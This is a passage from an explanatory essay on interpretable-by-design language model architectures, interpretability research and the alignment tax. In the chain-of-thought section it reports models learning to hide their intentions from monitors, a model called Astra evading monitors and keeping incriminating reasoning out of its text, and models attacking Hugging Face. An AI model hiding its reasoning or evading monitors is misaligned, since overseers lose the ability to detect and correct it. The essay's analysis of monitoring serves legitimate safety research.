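Researchers can then make an edit in the sparse model and test it in the dense one. Gao and colleagues found a channel in a sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. They calculated how the channel would change if a double mark were a single one, and applied that change to the dense model through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they edited the internal representation of a line beginning with "return" to resemble that of a line beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon,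 though the effect was weaker.

These are two edits to one four-layer model. They suggest the channels in the sparse model correspond to something the dense model uses, but the two models could still do the rest of the task differently.

Even so, bridges have an advantage over the converted polynomial copies in the previous section, because the sparse model is also trained to match the original layer by layer. As with those copies, researchers could still miss a backdoor. Matching a frontier model on all kinds of text would also be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow areas that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal.

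### Making activations readable instead

Anthropic tried a much cheaper change in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in feed-forward layers with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x).

This function mostly preserves a large value that stands alone, but shrinks values spread evenly across several neurons. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Its designers hoped this would encourage the network to give each feature its own neuron.

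At first, models with SoLU performed like standard ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after the SoLU removed this loss in performance. In models of up to 50 billion parameters, the remaining difference from standard models was equivalent to at most a 5% change in model size. Evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from looked at text that strongly activated it and judged whether a single idea explained most of the text. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%.

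Part of this gain was only apparent. SoLU shrinks spread-out values by dividing by the softmax's denominator, but the normalisation step then rescales the whole vector, cancelling that division. The network could therefore still store features across many neurons as small activations and recover them through normalisation. The evaluators saw only the activations before normalisation, where those features were easy to miss. Elhage and colleagues recognised this problem in the original paper. They later lost confidence in their measure as well, because a neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active may have several others when weakly active.

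The ParityTransformer, from *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), prevents this kind of hidden channel, at least in feed-forward layers. The input vector to each of these layers must be a combination of a few features from a fixed list, which contains many more features than the vector has dimensions. The layer receives nothing else, so it cannot act on a feature missing from the combination. A sparse autoencoder trained afterwards offers no such guarantee, because it may find features that the network never uses.

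Storing a long list of directions for every layer would take too much memory, so the model computes each direction from the feature's number. It writes the number in binary and, for each entry of the direction, counts the ones among a chosen subset of the digits. The entry is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd, and every entry has the same size. For vectors of length 1,024, this guarantees that the cosine similarity between any two directions is between about -0.06 and 0.06.

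At 205 million parameters, a ParityTransformer needed 9.4 times as many training tokens as a dense model to reach about the same loss, and each token took 1.47 times as long, so training took about 14 times as long overall. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 6.7 and 1.22, or about 8 times as long overall. Mack and colleagues quote a range of 8 to 14 times for the larger size, but their measurements put it at the lower end. The slowdown may therefore shrink with scale, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger dense model had been trained on only about two tokens per parameter.

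The resulting features are useful for controlling the model. On three tasks with known circuits, changing the ParityTransformer's answer took fewer feature edits than changing a dense model's answer using sparse autoencoders. But automatically written descriptions fitted its features less well, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder. The attention layers have no bottleneck, and what each feed-forward layer does with its features is as hard to analyse as in a standard model.

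### Guide Labs' concept module

Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, makes only the last step of the computation readable. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a concept module between an ordinary transformer and its output layer. The company released an 8-billion-parameter model with this module in February 2026 and published more detail in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

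The module splits the transformer's final vector h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

Known concepts are topics and tones that another model has labelled in the training text. Unknown concepts are directions that the network learns without labels, and there are three times as many. The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Users can see how much each concept raised or lowered the score, but not how the transformer detected the concept.

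In the first description of the module, every prediction had to go through the concepts, with no remainder. Guide Labs later kept a remainder because removing it reduced capability too much. In the 8-billion-parameter model, concepts make up about 88% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes the unknown concepts, so the share from concepts with a human label is smaller.

Guide Labs says the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount, which Ismail and colleagues call a "fixed tax". A small reduction is plausible, because the module adds only about 4% to the parameters at this size and leaves the transformer unchanged. But the company's evidence does not establish that the reduction is fixed. In its fitted curves, models with the module improve faster with compute than models without it, so the gap changes with scale. Guide Labs attributes this to its smallest models,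 in which the module makes up as much as 89% of the parameters and makes the loss unusually high. The comparison also has no 8-billion-parameter model without the module.

An exact breakdown of the output did not give reliable control either. After the main training run, Guide Labs tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction inside it. The concept appeared more strongly than when the researchers asked for it in the prompt, but the quality of the text fell, and about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The company then added a training phase that included steering.

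### Exact algebra or readable parts

The table compares the approaches. For each one, it lists the size of the largest model that researchers have trained, which may be larger than any they have explained in detail.

| Design | What becomes readable | What stays hard to read | Cost | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor transformer | exact interactions between inputs | which directions carry meaning | about 14% more training compute in one set of runs | about 500 million parameters |
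| Weight-sparse transformer | whole circuits for simple tasks | complex behaviour | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| SoLU | more of the strongly active neurons | features stored in small activations | almost none, after extra normalisation | 50 billion parameters |
| ParityTransformer | the inputs to feed-forward layers | attention, and what the layers compute | about 8 to 14 times the training time | 1.3 billion parameters |
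| Concept module | the step from concepts to output | the transformer that detects the concepts | small and fixed, according to Guide Labs | 8 billion parameters |

Among the other interpretable architectures, designs that force more of the network to be readable lose more capability. Polynomial models lose little even though every layer can be analyzed exactly, at least partly because they allow superposition, which sparse training gives up a lot of capability to suppress. SoLU's capability loss became small only when an extra step let superposition back in. A small loss therefore doesn't show that bilinear layers achieve what sparse weights do.

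Weight sparsity also weakens the original argument for removing elementwise nonlinearities. Sharkey's objection to ReLU is that each input's effect depends on all the others. This matters much less if a neuron has only four inputs, because a researcher can tabulate what it does. On present evidence, weight-sparse models are better for completely explaining a simple behaviour in a small language model. Polynomial models are far more practical to train and are better for calculations that must hold for every input, such as error bounds or comparisons between two networks.

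The two approaches are compatible, but none of these rival designs fully combines them. Gao and colleagues' models keep GELU, softmax and a step that discards small activations, none of which is a polynomial. Pearce and colleagues partly combined the approaches by starting from bilinear layers, which are polynomial, and rewriting their weights in terms of sparse autoencoder features, but they added the sparse features after training.

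A bilinear layer with sparse weights would be simple to analyse. Gao and colleagues generally leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights. If each branch of a bilinear layer read four inputs, one hidden entry would contain at most 16 products, and an output that used four such entries would contain at most 64. A researcher could list these products instead of compressing hundreds of thousands of pairs into eigenvectors, and would have less need for an autoencoder to find meaningful directions. The products would also show exactly what each weight computes, unlike the rules found by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim.

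Such a model would still need a lot of compute, because the hardware problem comes from the scattered weights, not the activation function. It might also have trouble with steps like the threshold in the list circuit, which depends on softmax. A small version would be enough to test whether sparse training gives bilinear layers recognisable parts, and how much the two restrictions together reduce capability.

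## Would developers accept a capability cost?

No frontier developer appears to have announced a model with bilinear feed-forward layers or bilinear attention. Shazeer tested a bilinear layer at Google in 2020, but his goal was lower loss, and developers went on to adopt SwiGLU, which did slightly better. This suggests that when two layers are about equally easy to build, developers will by default choose the one that predicts text slightly better.

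Pessimists expect this default to persist because a developer that adopts a less capable architecture would lose customers to competitors. Riggs partly agrees, and doubts that anyone would deploy a tensor transformer at the frontier if it scaled 50% worse. Developers' choices are harder to predict if the capability loss is smaller, and nobody has yet demonstrated the benefits on a large model.

### The alignment tax

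AI safety researchers call what a developer gives up to make a system safe an alignment tax. LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* describes a range from no tax, where a developer has no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where aligning a system makes it useless. The entry credits Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, with distinguishing two responses. Companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can lower it by improving the algorithms that are easier to align. Riggs's experiments take the second approach, because a better variant of bilinear attention would reduce what developers give up.

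Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, divides the cost further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the model worse at something customers want. A development tax is the money and staff time spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computation the safer model needs at run time to match the less safe one. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between companies' models.

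Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Both rivals became more widely used. He concedes that the products differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the restrictions.

A tensor transformer could incur all three taxes. It may perform worse for the same compute, engineers would have to write and tune new software for it, and researchers would need time before release to read the weights. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each small circuit in their sparse models, so reading a large model could take a long time unless researchers automate it. Although these are called alignment taxes, changing the architecture only gives researchers a better chance of finding out what is wrong with the model, and doesn't itself make the model behave any better.

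Leike also gives InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, as an example of a tax that a developer paid. He guesses that it added 5 to 20% to GPT-3's development cost. Evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. So a developer will spend that much on alignment when customers notice the benefit. Customers would not notice readable weights unless the readability led to a model that made fewer mistakes.

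### What 4%, 15% and 50% would cost

On a training run that costs $100 million, a handicap of 4% adds $4 million if the developer buys enough extra compute to make up for it. The extra compute also takes time to acquire. Suppose the compute available for training grows by a factor g each year, and an architecture needs 1 + c times as much compute as the standard one. A developer using it can match today's standard model after t years, where gᵗ = 1 + c. This gives

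t = ln(1 + c) ÷ ln(g).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

| Extra compute needed | Extra cost on $100 million | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at sixfold to fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4 million | 9 days | 8 to 10 days |
| 15% | $15 million | 32 days | 28 to 37 days |
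| 50% | $50 million | 92 days | 83 to 107 days |

A nine-day delay would hardly matter. Three months is a long time to trail a rival's frontier model, which supports Riggs's doubt about a 50% handicap. The 15% row is the most relevant to a full tensor transformer, because Riggs's runs imply that it needs about 14% more training compute, which amounts to a 30-day delay.

A developer with a constant 15% handicap stays about a month behind where it would otherwise have been, and this delay does not accumulate from year to year. The dollar cost of the handicap does grow, because training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Fifteen percent of a $100 million run is $15 million, but 15% of the equivalent run two years later would be about $184 million.

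The formula assumes that the handicap is the same at every scale, which nobody has established, and that the developer's compute grows smoothly. In practice, developers plan a few large runs around the chips they expect to have. A developer that could not get 15% more chips would have to release a slightly weaker model or train for longer.

The table also leaves out the cost of running the finished model. Riggs's models with bilinear attention were about 10% larger, so on short texts they would need about 10% more computation for each word they produce. This would raise a developer's cost of serving such texts by roughly 10%, and for a popular model the increase could easily exceed the extra training cost.

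### What developers have paid to keep reasoning readable

Developers already face a similar choice over chains of thought, the text that reasoning models write while working through a problem. Monitors, usually other AI models, check this text for signs of misbehaviour. If developers gave up capability to keep it readable, they might do the same to make weights readable.

Developers have given up some capability to keep their models' reasoning monitorable. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that light training against the verdicts of a monitor that reads the chain of thought could make models more capable and better aligned. With too much of this training, models kept cheating and learned to leave their intentions out of the text. The paper suggested that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training the chain of thought directly. OpenAI has since said that it aims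 to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought and will report on monitorability when it releases frontier reasoning models. The sacrifice is probably small, since heavy training of this kind backfires anyway.

OpenAI described a different version of the tax in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute. OpenAI wrote that accepting this tax "may become necessary" as models improve and the stakes rise. It presented the smaller model as an option but did not commit to using it.

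The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested these intentions. Kahn (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that OpenAI built part of the model as a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. This lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. More than a year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that architectures with more hidden reasoning might lose the safety benefit of readable text.

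OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. An independent analysis, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, also judged that OpenAI had probably used fewer loops than would have been useful. If so, this is the closest a frontier developer has come to accepting a less efficient architecture for the sake of transparency, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much performance it gave up. Even limited looping was still a move towards efficiency and away from readable reasoning, compared with a model without loops.

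Astra turned out to be harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI released it anyway, though it also judged Astra better aligned overall and added monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost". Looping may not have caused the difficulty, since Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

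Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe the difficulty as a coordination problem. Most frontier developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that its competitors will too. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish comparable measurements, which would give each some assurance about the others and make a decline in monitorability embarrassing. They acknowledge that OpenAI published Astra's decline, attracted a lot of criticism and released the model anyway, so embarrassment may not be enough.

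Developers therefore do make sacrifices for transparency, but mostly ones that don't reduce the model's capabilities. OpenAI can quickly scale back its monitoring if it becomes too expensive, whereas a developer can't easily change a model's architecture after training it. Monitoring chains of thought had also proved useful before OpenAI expanded it. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Weight-based analysis has had no comparable success on a frontier model.

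Astra may nevertheless make such analysis more attractive. OpenAI concluded from its results that researchers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Readable weights would also avoid one commercial drawback of readable reasoning. Rivals can train their own models on any reasoning text they can see, but customers who use a model over the internet never see its weights.

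### MiniMax changes its attention twice

The Chinese developer MiniMax has tried a kind of attention that needs less compute in a commercial model. Its MiniMax-Text-01 combined ordinary softmax attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention that keeps a running total, as bilinear attention can. For its later M2 model, MiniMax went back to full softmax attention. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) also published for a wider audience.

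In small-scale tests, the mixed design looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. MiniMax developed new small-scale tests for this weakness and improved the mixed design until it seemed to catch up. But Sun could not say whether those tests would still predict performance in larger models, or whether the design had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

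That is a reason to be cautious about Riggs's results, which come from small models and measure only loss. MiniMax missed the problem even though it had tested its small models on actual tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because bilinear attention keeps a much larger running total than ordinary linear attention with the same head size, so it may lose less information. It can also compute each attention weight directly on short texts. But a developer would need large and expensive experiments to find out whether these differences solve the problem.

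Sun's other complaints concern software and hardware problems, all of which Sun thought were solvable. Linear attention should need less computation than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens, but many versions spend so much time moving data in and out of memory that they leave much of a chip's computing power unused. Linear attention is also more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and an earlier MiniMax model had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. Commercial services save money with further techniques, such as storing the results for text that many requests share, and engineers would have to make each of these work with linear attention.

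MiniMax also tried to convert a model during continued pre-training so that some of its attention covered only nearby text. Performance got noticeably worse as texts grew longer. Sun attributes this to the model having learned important long-range attention patterns early in training, which later training could hardly change. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model into a tensor transformer to avoid paying for a new training run might have the same problem.

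In 2026, MiniMax abandoned full attention again. Its M3 model uses sparse attention, which selects a few blocks of the earlier text and applies ordinary softmax attention to them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in a model with 109 billion parameters, this design reduced attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 at a length of one million tokens. It did about as well as full attention on most benchmarks but was somewhat worse at retrieving information from long texts. MiniMax says that at the same length, M3 as a whole uses one-twentieth as much computation per token as the previous generation.

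So a serious developer will replace part of the transformer, write new low-level software for it and even accept a known weakness. MiniMax did this for a very large saving that it could measure and pass on to customers, and it kept the softmax. Developers would have to justify a similar effort on a polynomial architecture mainly by its benefits for interpretability.

### The cost of switching

Apart from any loss in capability, a developer would need fast kernels for bilinear attention, both for training and for serving customers. Writing kernels used to require scarce specialists, but AI has made it easier. MiniMax gave its M3 model a code skeleton that could not run and had it work alone for about 24 hours on a kernel for low-precision matrix multiplication. The model's first version reached 7.6% of the chip's peak speed, and its best reached 71.3%. MiniMax estimates that an experienced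 team would need one to two weeks to write such a kernel. Writing kernels for bilinear attention is a different task, but the lack of them now looks like a minor obstacle.

Tuning is harder to speed up because it requires training runs. Sun notes that architectures respond differently to different data and optimisers, so an experiment on last month's data might have the opposite result today. Three trial runs at a tenth of the final scale would add $30 million to a $100 million project, twice the $15 million that a 15% handicap would add. The developer could spread that cost over several generations of models, as long as the results still applied to them.

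The large run could also fail. If the new architecture adds a 10% chance of losing a $100 million run, the expected loss is $10 million, more than the cost of the extra compute in the 4% row. Losing a three-month run would also delay the developer by about as much as a 50% handicap. The 10% figure is an illustration, but nobody can give a better estimate until someone trains a large tensor transformer.

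Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which adds a further complication. A router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, and choosing among blocks is not a polynomial operation. Riggs thinks most of the benefit would remain, because each possible route through the network would still be a polynomial. But there would be many more routes to analyse, and comparing two whole models would require accounting for when each route applies.

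### Reasons a developer might pay anyway

The loss in capability could be close to zero. Riggs conservatively estimates that tensor transformers are 90% as efficient as standard ones, which means 11% more compute, or a delay of about 24 days in the formula above. A developer could shorten the delay by changing only the feed-forward layers and keeping softmax attention. In the from-scratch comparisons, bilinear layers needed at most about 8% more training than SwiGLU, or a delay of about 17 days.

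This partial switch seems the most likely way for these designs to enter a frontier model. It would reduce capability only slightly and allow exact analysis of each feed-forward layer. But the benefit would be smaller than that of a full switch, because the network as a whole wouldn't be polynomial, so developers couldn't use tensor similarity to compare whole models or check for backdoors without data.

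Savings on long texts could also offset the capability lost by changing the attention, but this argument is weaker now that full softmax attention is no longer the only serious alternative. At a million tokens, bilinear attention needs only about a sixtieth of the arithmetic of full softmax attention, but MiniMax's sparse attention already achieves a 28-fold reduction. Bilinear attention would therefore need about half the arithmetic of sparse attention, and the slow memory operations Sun describes could cancel that advantage.

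Governments could also require transparency from everyone. Leike's claim about competitive markets applies when nobody enforces a common standard. If every developer had to accept a 15% handicap, none would lose customers to the others because of it, and frontier models would arrive about a month later. Developers not covered by the rule would still gain an advantage. After the Astra reports, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable chains of thought, which he said would need careful technical specifications.

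A standard for readable weights would be much harder to specify. A rule requiring polynomial layers would be easy to check but would not ensure that anyone understood the model. Requiring developers to explain a model's behaviour would be closer to the aim, but a tensor transformer would not yet help them do so, since Riggs cannot yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small. Outside auditors would also need access to the weights, which developers guard closely. Corporate customers could put similar demands in their contracts, but they too would have to decide what counts as an adequate explanation.

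Developers might be most willing to accept a loss of capability in models they don't sell. Leike argues that performance taxes matter much less for AI systems that do alignment research, because those systems aren't competing for customers. If this research normally takes compute worth 1% of the cost of developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which might be acceptable. A 14% handicap would raise it to 1.14%. The same reasoning applies to the models that developers use as monitors. A developer has good reason to want a monitor it can inspect, and could accept one somewhat less capable than the model being monitored.

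### Showing the benefit first

Developers won't accept a loss of capability until someone shows that the architecture makes large models understandable, and showing this requires a large model with that architecture. The existing demonstrations are far too small. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who present the modified architecture as the drawback of their similarity measure, tested the measure on a language model with two layers.

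This circular problem is hardest to escape at the frontier, where a single run costs hundreds of times more than a research group can spend. Outsiders can train much smaller models themselves. Riggs's $500 of experiments included four models of about 500 million parameters, so each cost at most about $125. A model with 7 billion parameters is 14 times larger, and training it on 14 times as much data would take about 200 times the compute, or roughly $25,000 at the same price. Riggs only counted training up to a loss of 3.0, so training a model until it was useful would cost several times more, but a modest research grant could still cover it.

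Training costs therefore do not prevent a convincing demonstration today. If researchers could explain a tensor transformer of 100 million parameters much better than a standard model of the same size, they would have a strong case for funding a larger one. They could then repeat the comparison at each size to show developers whether the benefit persisted. So far, nobody has demonstrated such an improvement at the smallest size that handles ordinary text.

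Even after a good result at 7 billion parameters, the largest models would still be at least a hundred times larger. MiniMax's experience suggests that developers would be right to worry about problems that appear only at scale. A developer could limit its risk by training one of its smaller commercial models with bilinear feed-forward layers. This would test the software, show how the layers affect quality, and give the developer's interpretability researchers a realistic model to study. If the model were only as good as the standard version, the developer would have lost little.

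### Single-task and scientific models

Riggs does not think the value of tensor transformers depends mainly on frontier developers adopting them. He distinguishes tasks by how serious a failure is. If an AI writes a wrong mathematical proof, a checker rejects it and the AI tries again, so low reliability is acceptable. A self-driving car has to be right nearly every time. Riggs proposes small tensor transformers for tasks that need high reliability, either trained directly or distilled from a larger model. He hopes they could earn enough money to draw investment away from unreliable general systems. He adds that countries could still share the benefits of such models if they agreed to pause general AI development.

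A 14% increase would add less than $20 to a $125 training run, so the main question is whether the small model is accurate enough. The three-layer χ-net that Dooms and colleagues trained to recognise house numbers made about 15% more errors than a comparable ReLU network. A manufacturer of driving systems would accept the extra errors only if reading the weights let engineers remove more errors than the architecture added.

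A polynomial also doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. A network has a global Lipschitz constant if changing the input never changes the output by more than a fixed multiple of the size of that change. Bilinear layers have no such constant, as Riggs acknowledges, because their outputs grow with the square of their inputs. SwiGLU has the same problem, but many older networks built from ReLU layers do not. Engineers could limit the size of the inputs and calculate bounds from the weights within that range, but nobody has shown that those bounds would be tight enough to be useful for a whole driving system.

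The case for interpretable models in serious decisions is older than tensor transformers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) traces a tradition of models that are interpretable by design, including decision trees and linear models. The best-known defence of such models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation produced afterwards for an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that always agreed with the model would make the model unnecessary. She also rejects the claim that interpretable models are always less accurate. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used by American courts.

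Rudin's argument gives tensor transformers only limited support. Her strongest examples use tables of data whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age, and for many of these problems a short list of rules is a better choice than any neural network. A person can read her three rules in a few seconds, whereas a polynomial with billions of coefficients must be compressed before anyone can interpret it that way, and the compressed version may leave out part of what the model does. Polynomial architectures would be most useful for problems where simple models fail, such as those involving images, sound or biological sequences, but a network small enough to analyse still works well. The digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues meet both conditions, but there is little demand for better digit classifiers.

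General models may also take over these markets. Their developers can spread the cost of training over millions of customers, while the maker of a single-task model has to recover its costs from one kind of user. A specialised model that is ahead today has to stay ahead of general models whose training compute grows fivefold a year. A hospital or bank might reasonably prefer a general model that made far fewer mistakes to a model it could inspect. Specialised models are safer from this competition where devices have little computing power, answers must come within milliseconds, or a regulator approves one fixed version.

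Developers of scientific models are more likely to accept lower capability, because they may be building a model in order to understand it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that when an AI system outperforms human-designed tools in a science, as in protein folding, it probably represents something about the world that scientists do not yet know. Riggs suggests applying tensor transformers to biological data to work out how genes regulate one another, which could lead to more targeted medicines. This is only a proposal, and scientists can also apply sparse autoencoders to the standard models they already have. But a biologist looking for hypotheses can tolerate slightly worse predictions, and can test an interpretation of the weights with a laboratory experiment.

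## Are small bilinear models a good choice for research?

Small tensor transformers take little compute to train, so researchers can study them even if no developer adopts them. They would serve as proxies, which researchers study because they are easier to analyse than the models they want to understand. Most interpretability researchers already rely on proxies such as GPT-2, so the choice is between imperfect proxies.

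### Riggs's argument

In 2026, Riggs urged researchers who interpret models with fewer than a billion parameters to switch to tensor transformers, which are built from sums and products. He was thinking of several groups doing mathematical work. Some study singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of its loss function, and others try to prove what a network will do. Their methods don't yet work on large models, and Riggs argues that tensor transformers would let them make full use of linear algebra.

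Riggs expects researchers to object that tensor transformers aren't real models, and answers that the small models they study now also differ from frontier models. Large open models such as DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 use SwiGLU, which has two input matrices. A bilinear layer also has two, but GPT-2's feed-forward layers have only one, and no gate. Riggs therefore thinks some results from layers like GPT-2's may not hold in current models, and gives the removal of normalisation by fine-tuning as an example. He also argues that a tensor transformer is the easier case, so a researcher who can't solve a problem there shouldn't expect to solve it in a standard model.

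The comparison with GPT-2 is fair, but it mostly shows that GPT-2 is out of date. Researchers who want a small model that resembles a frontier model can use TinyLlama or the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. Both use SwiGLU and softmax attention. Tensor transformers resemble frontier models less than these do, so the case for using them depends on how much easier they are to analyse.

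### What a bilinear layer shares with SwiGLU

The similarity Riggs describes is partial, as we can see from a single hidden entry. Let u be the entry's value after multiplying the input by L, and v its value after multiplying by R. Each layer computes a number from u and v, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to its output.

| u | v | ReLU: max(u, 0) | SwiGLU: swish(u) · v | Bilinear: u · v |
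|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 11.8 | 12 |
| 4 | −3 | 4 | −11.8 | −12 |
| −4 | 3 | 0 | −0.2 | −12 |
| −4 | −3 | 0 | 0.2 | 12 |

When u is positive, SwiGLU almost matches the bilinear layer, and the entries of both can be positive or negative. Riggs points out that a gated layer can therefore use one output vector for two properties that never occur together, adding it for one and subtracting it for the other. A ReLU entry can only add its vector. When u is negative, the SwiGLU entry is close to zero, like a ReLU entry, while the bilinear entry is not reduced.

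A bilinear layer is therefore the better stand-in for studying how gated layers use signs, or how their outputs grow with their inputs. A ReLU layer is better for studying how neurons switch off, which seems to matter a lot in real models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, report that neurons in standard models are sparse. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites their finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. A bilinear entry is close to zero only when u or v is close to zero, so a bilinear network may well spread its computation over more neurons.

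Riggs expects larger differences in attention and thinks bilinear attention's more spread-out patterns suit board games such as chess and Othello. That is a good reason for a researcher who cares mainly about feed-forward layers to keep softmax attention and change only those layers.

### Is the easier case really easier?

Riggs's claim holds if every method that works on a standard model also works on a tensor transformer. This is roughly true of tools. Researchers can train sparse autoencoders on a tensor transformer's activations, disable its parts and run it on test data, just as they can with a standard model. They can also analyse its weights exactly, so switching adds to their tools without removing any.

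But the model may be harder to interpret. Softmax attention often concentrates on a few positions, so a researcher can see which earlier word a head is using. Bilinear attention makes this harder, and its negative weights can obscure simple rules, as they did for two rules in Riggs's toy language. A researcher who gets stuck on a tensor transformer may therefore be struggling with a quirk of the architecture rather than a fundamental problem.

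Researchers could test Riggs's diagnosis by training a standard model of the same size on the same data and attempting the same problem on both models, using tools that work on both. Failing on both would support the diagnosis. If they succeeded only on the standard model, that would mean the problem is harder to solve on the tensor transformer.

Under Riggs's reasoning, a success on the tensor transformer would prove less than a failure, because solving an easy case doesn't guarantee a solution to a harder one. If he is right, the main benefit is that researchers can discard bad ideas quickly.

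### Checking methods against an exact answer

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues claim that these models would "earn their place as test beds" because of a different advantage. They warn that an explanation can reproduce a network's activations almost perfectly and still describe a different algorithm from the one the network uses. Tensor similarity can expose this mismatch in polynomial networks, but they argue that today's standard networks don't appear to allow a comparable measure.

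This suggests a way around the objection that a method designed for polynomials may teach us nothing about other networks. The eigenvector analysis of Pearce and colleagues has this problem, because an ordinary ReLU or SwiGLU layer has no interaction matrix. But researchers could also use a polynomial network to test a general method, such as one that prunes a model down to a small circuit. They could run it on a bilinear model and calculate exactly how far the circuit's function is from the function it should explain. Drori's pruned circuits for sparse models often followed a different rule from the full model, and this test could expose that kind of error. The method's reliability would need to transfer to other networks, even if the findings about the bilinear model did not.

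The calculation works only if the explanation is a polynomial too. An ordinary sparse autoencoder contains a ReLU or something similar, so tensor similarity can't evaluate it directly, although it could evaluate a bilinear one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have not yet used it to evaluate explanations. Their experiments mainly compare saved versions of the same network.

In one of those experiments, researchers trained a single bilinear layer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Networks trained on this task often memorise their training examples long before they get new ones right, a delay known as grokking. The bilinear layer did the same, and its accuracy on new examples eventually jumped from chance to perfect. Tensor similarity, an exact measure, showed that the network kept reorganising after the jump. The frequencies it used to represent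 numbers settled only near the end of training, at about the time its loss reached its minimum. The researchers could see this without working out the network's whole algorithm.

Modular addition is an unusually friendly task for a bilinear layer, however. A network can represent the numbers a and b as angles and combine them with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

where w is a frequency. The right-hand side is a difference of two products, which a bilinear layer can compute directly and a ReLU layer has to approximate. Success here is a poor guide to tasks that depend on thresholds or on picking one item out of many.

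### The precedent of attention-only transformers

The best evidence that a simplified architecture can be worth studying is 2021 work by Elhage and colleagues. They removed the feed-forward layers from transformers, kept softmax attention, and studied models with at most two layers. Almost nobody would deploy such models, but studying them led the researchers to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

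Suppose a text reads "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage. Ada". A head in the first layer copies into each position some information about the word before it, so the position of "Lovelace" records that it follows "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer uses that record to attend to "Lovelace" and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. The second head needs the first head's output, so a one-layer model of this kind can't do this.

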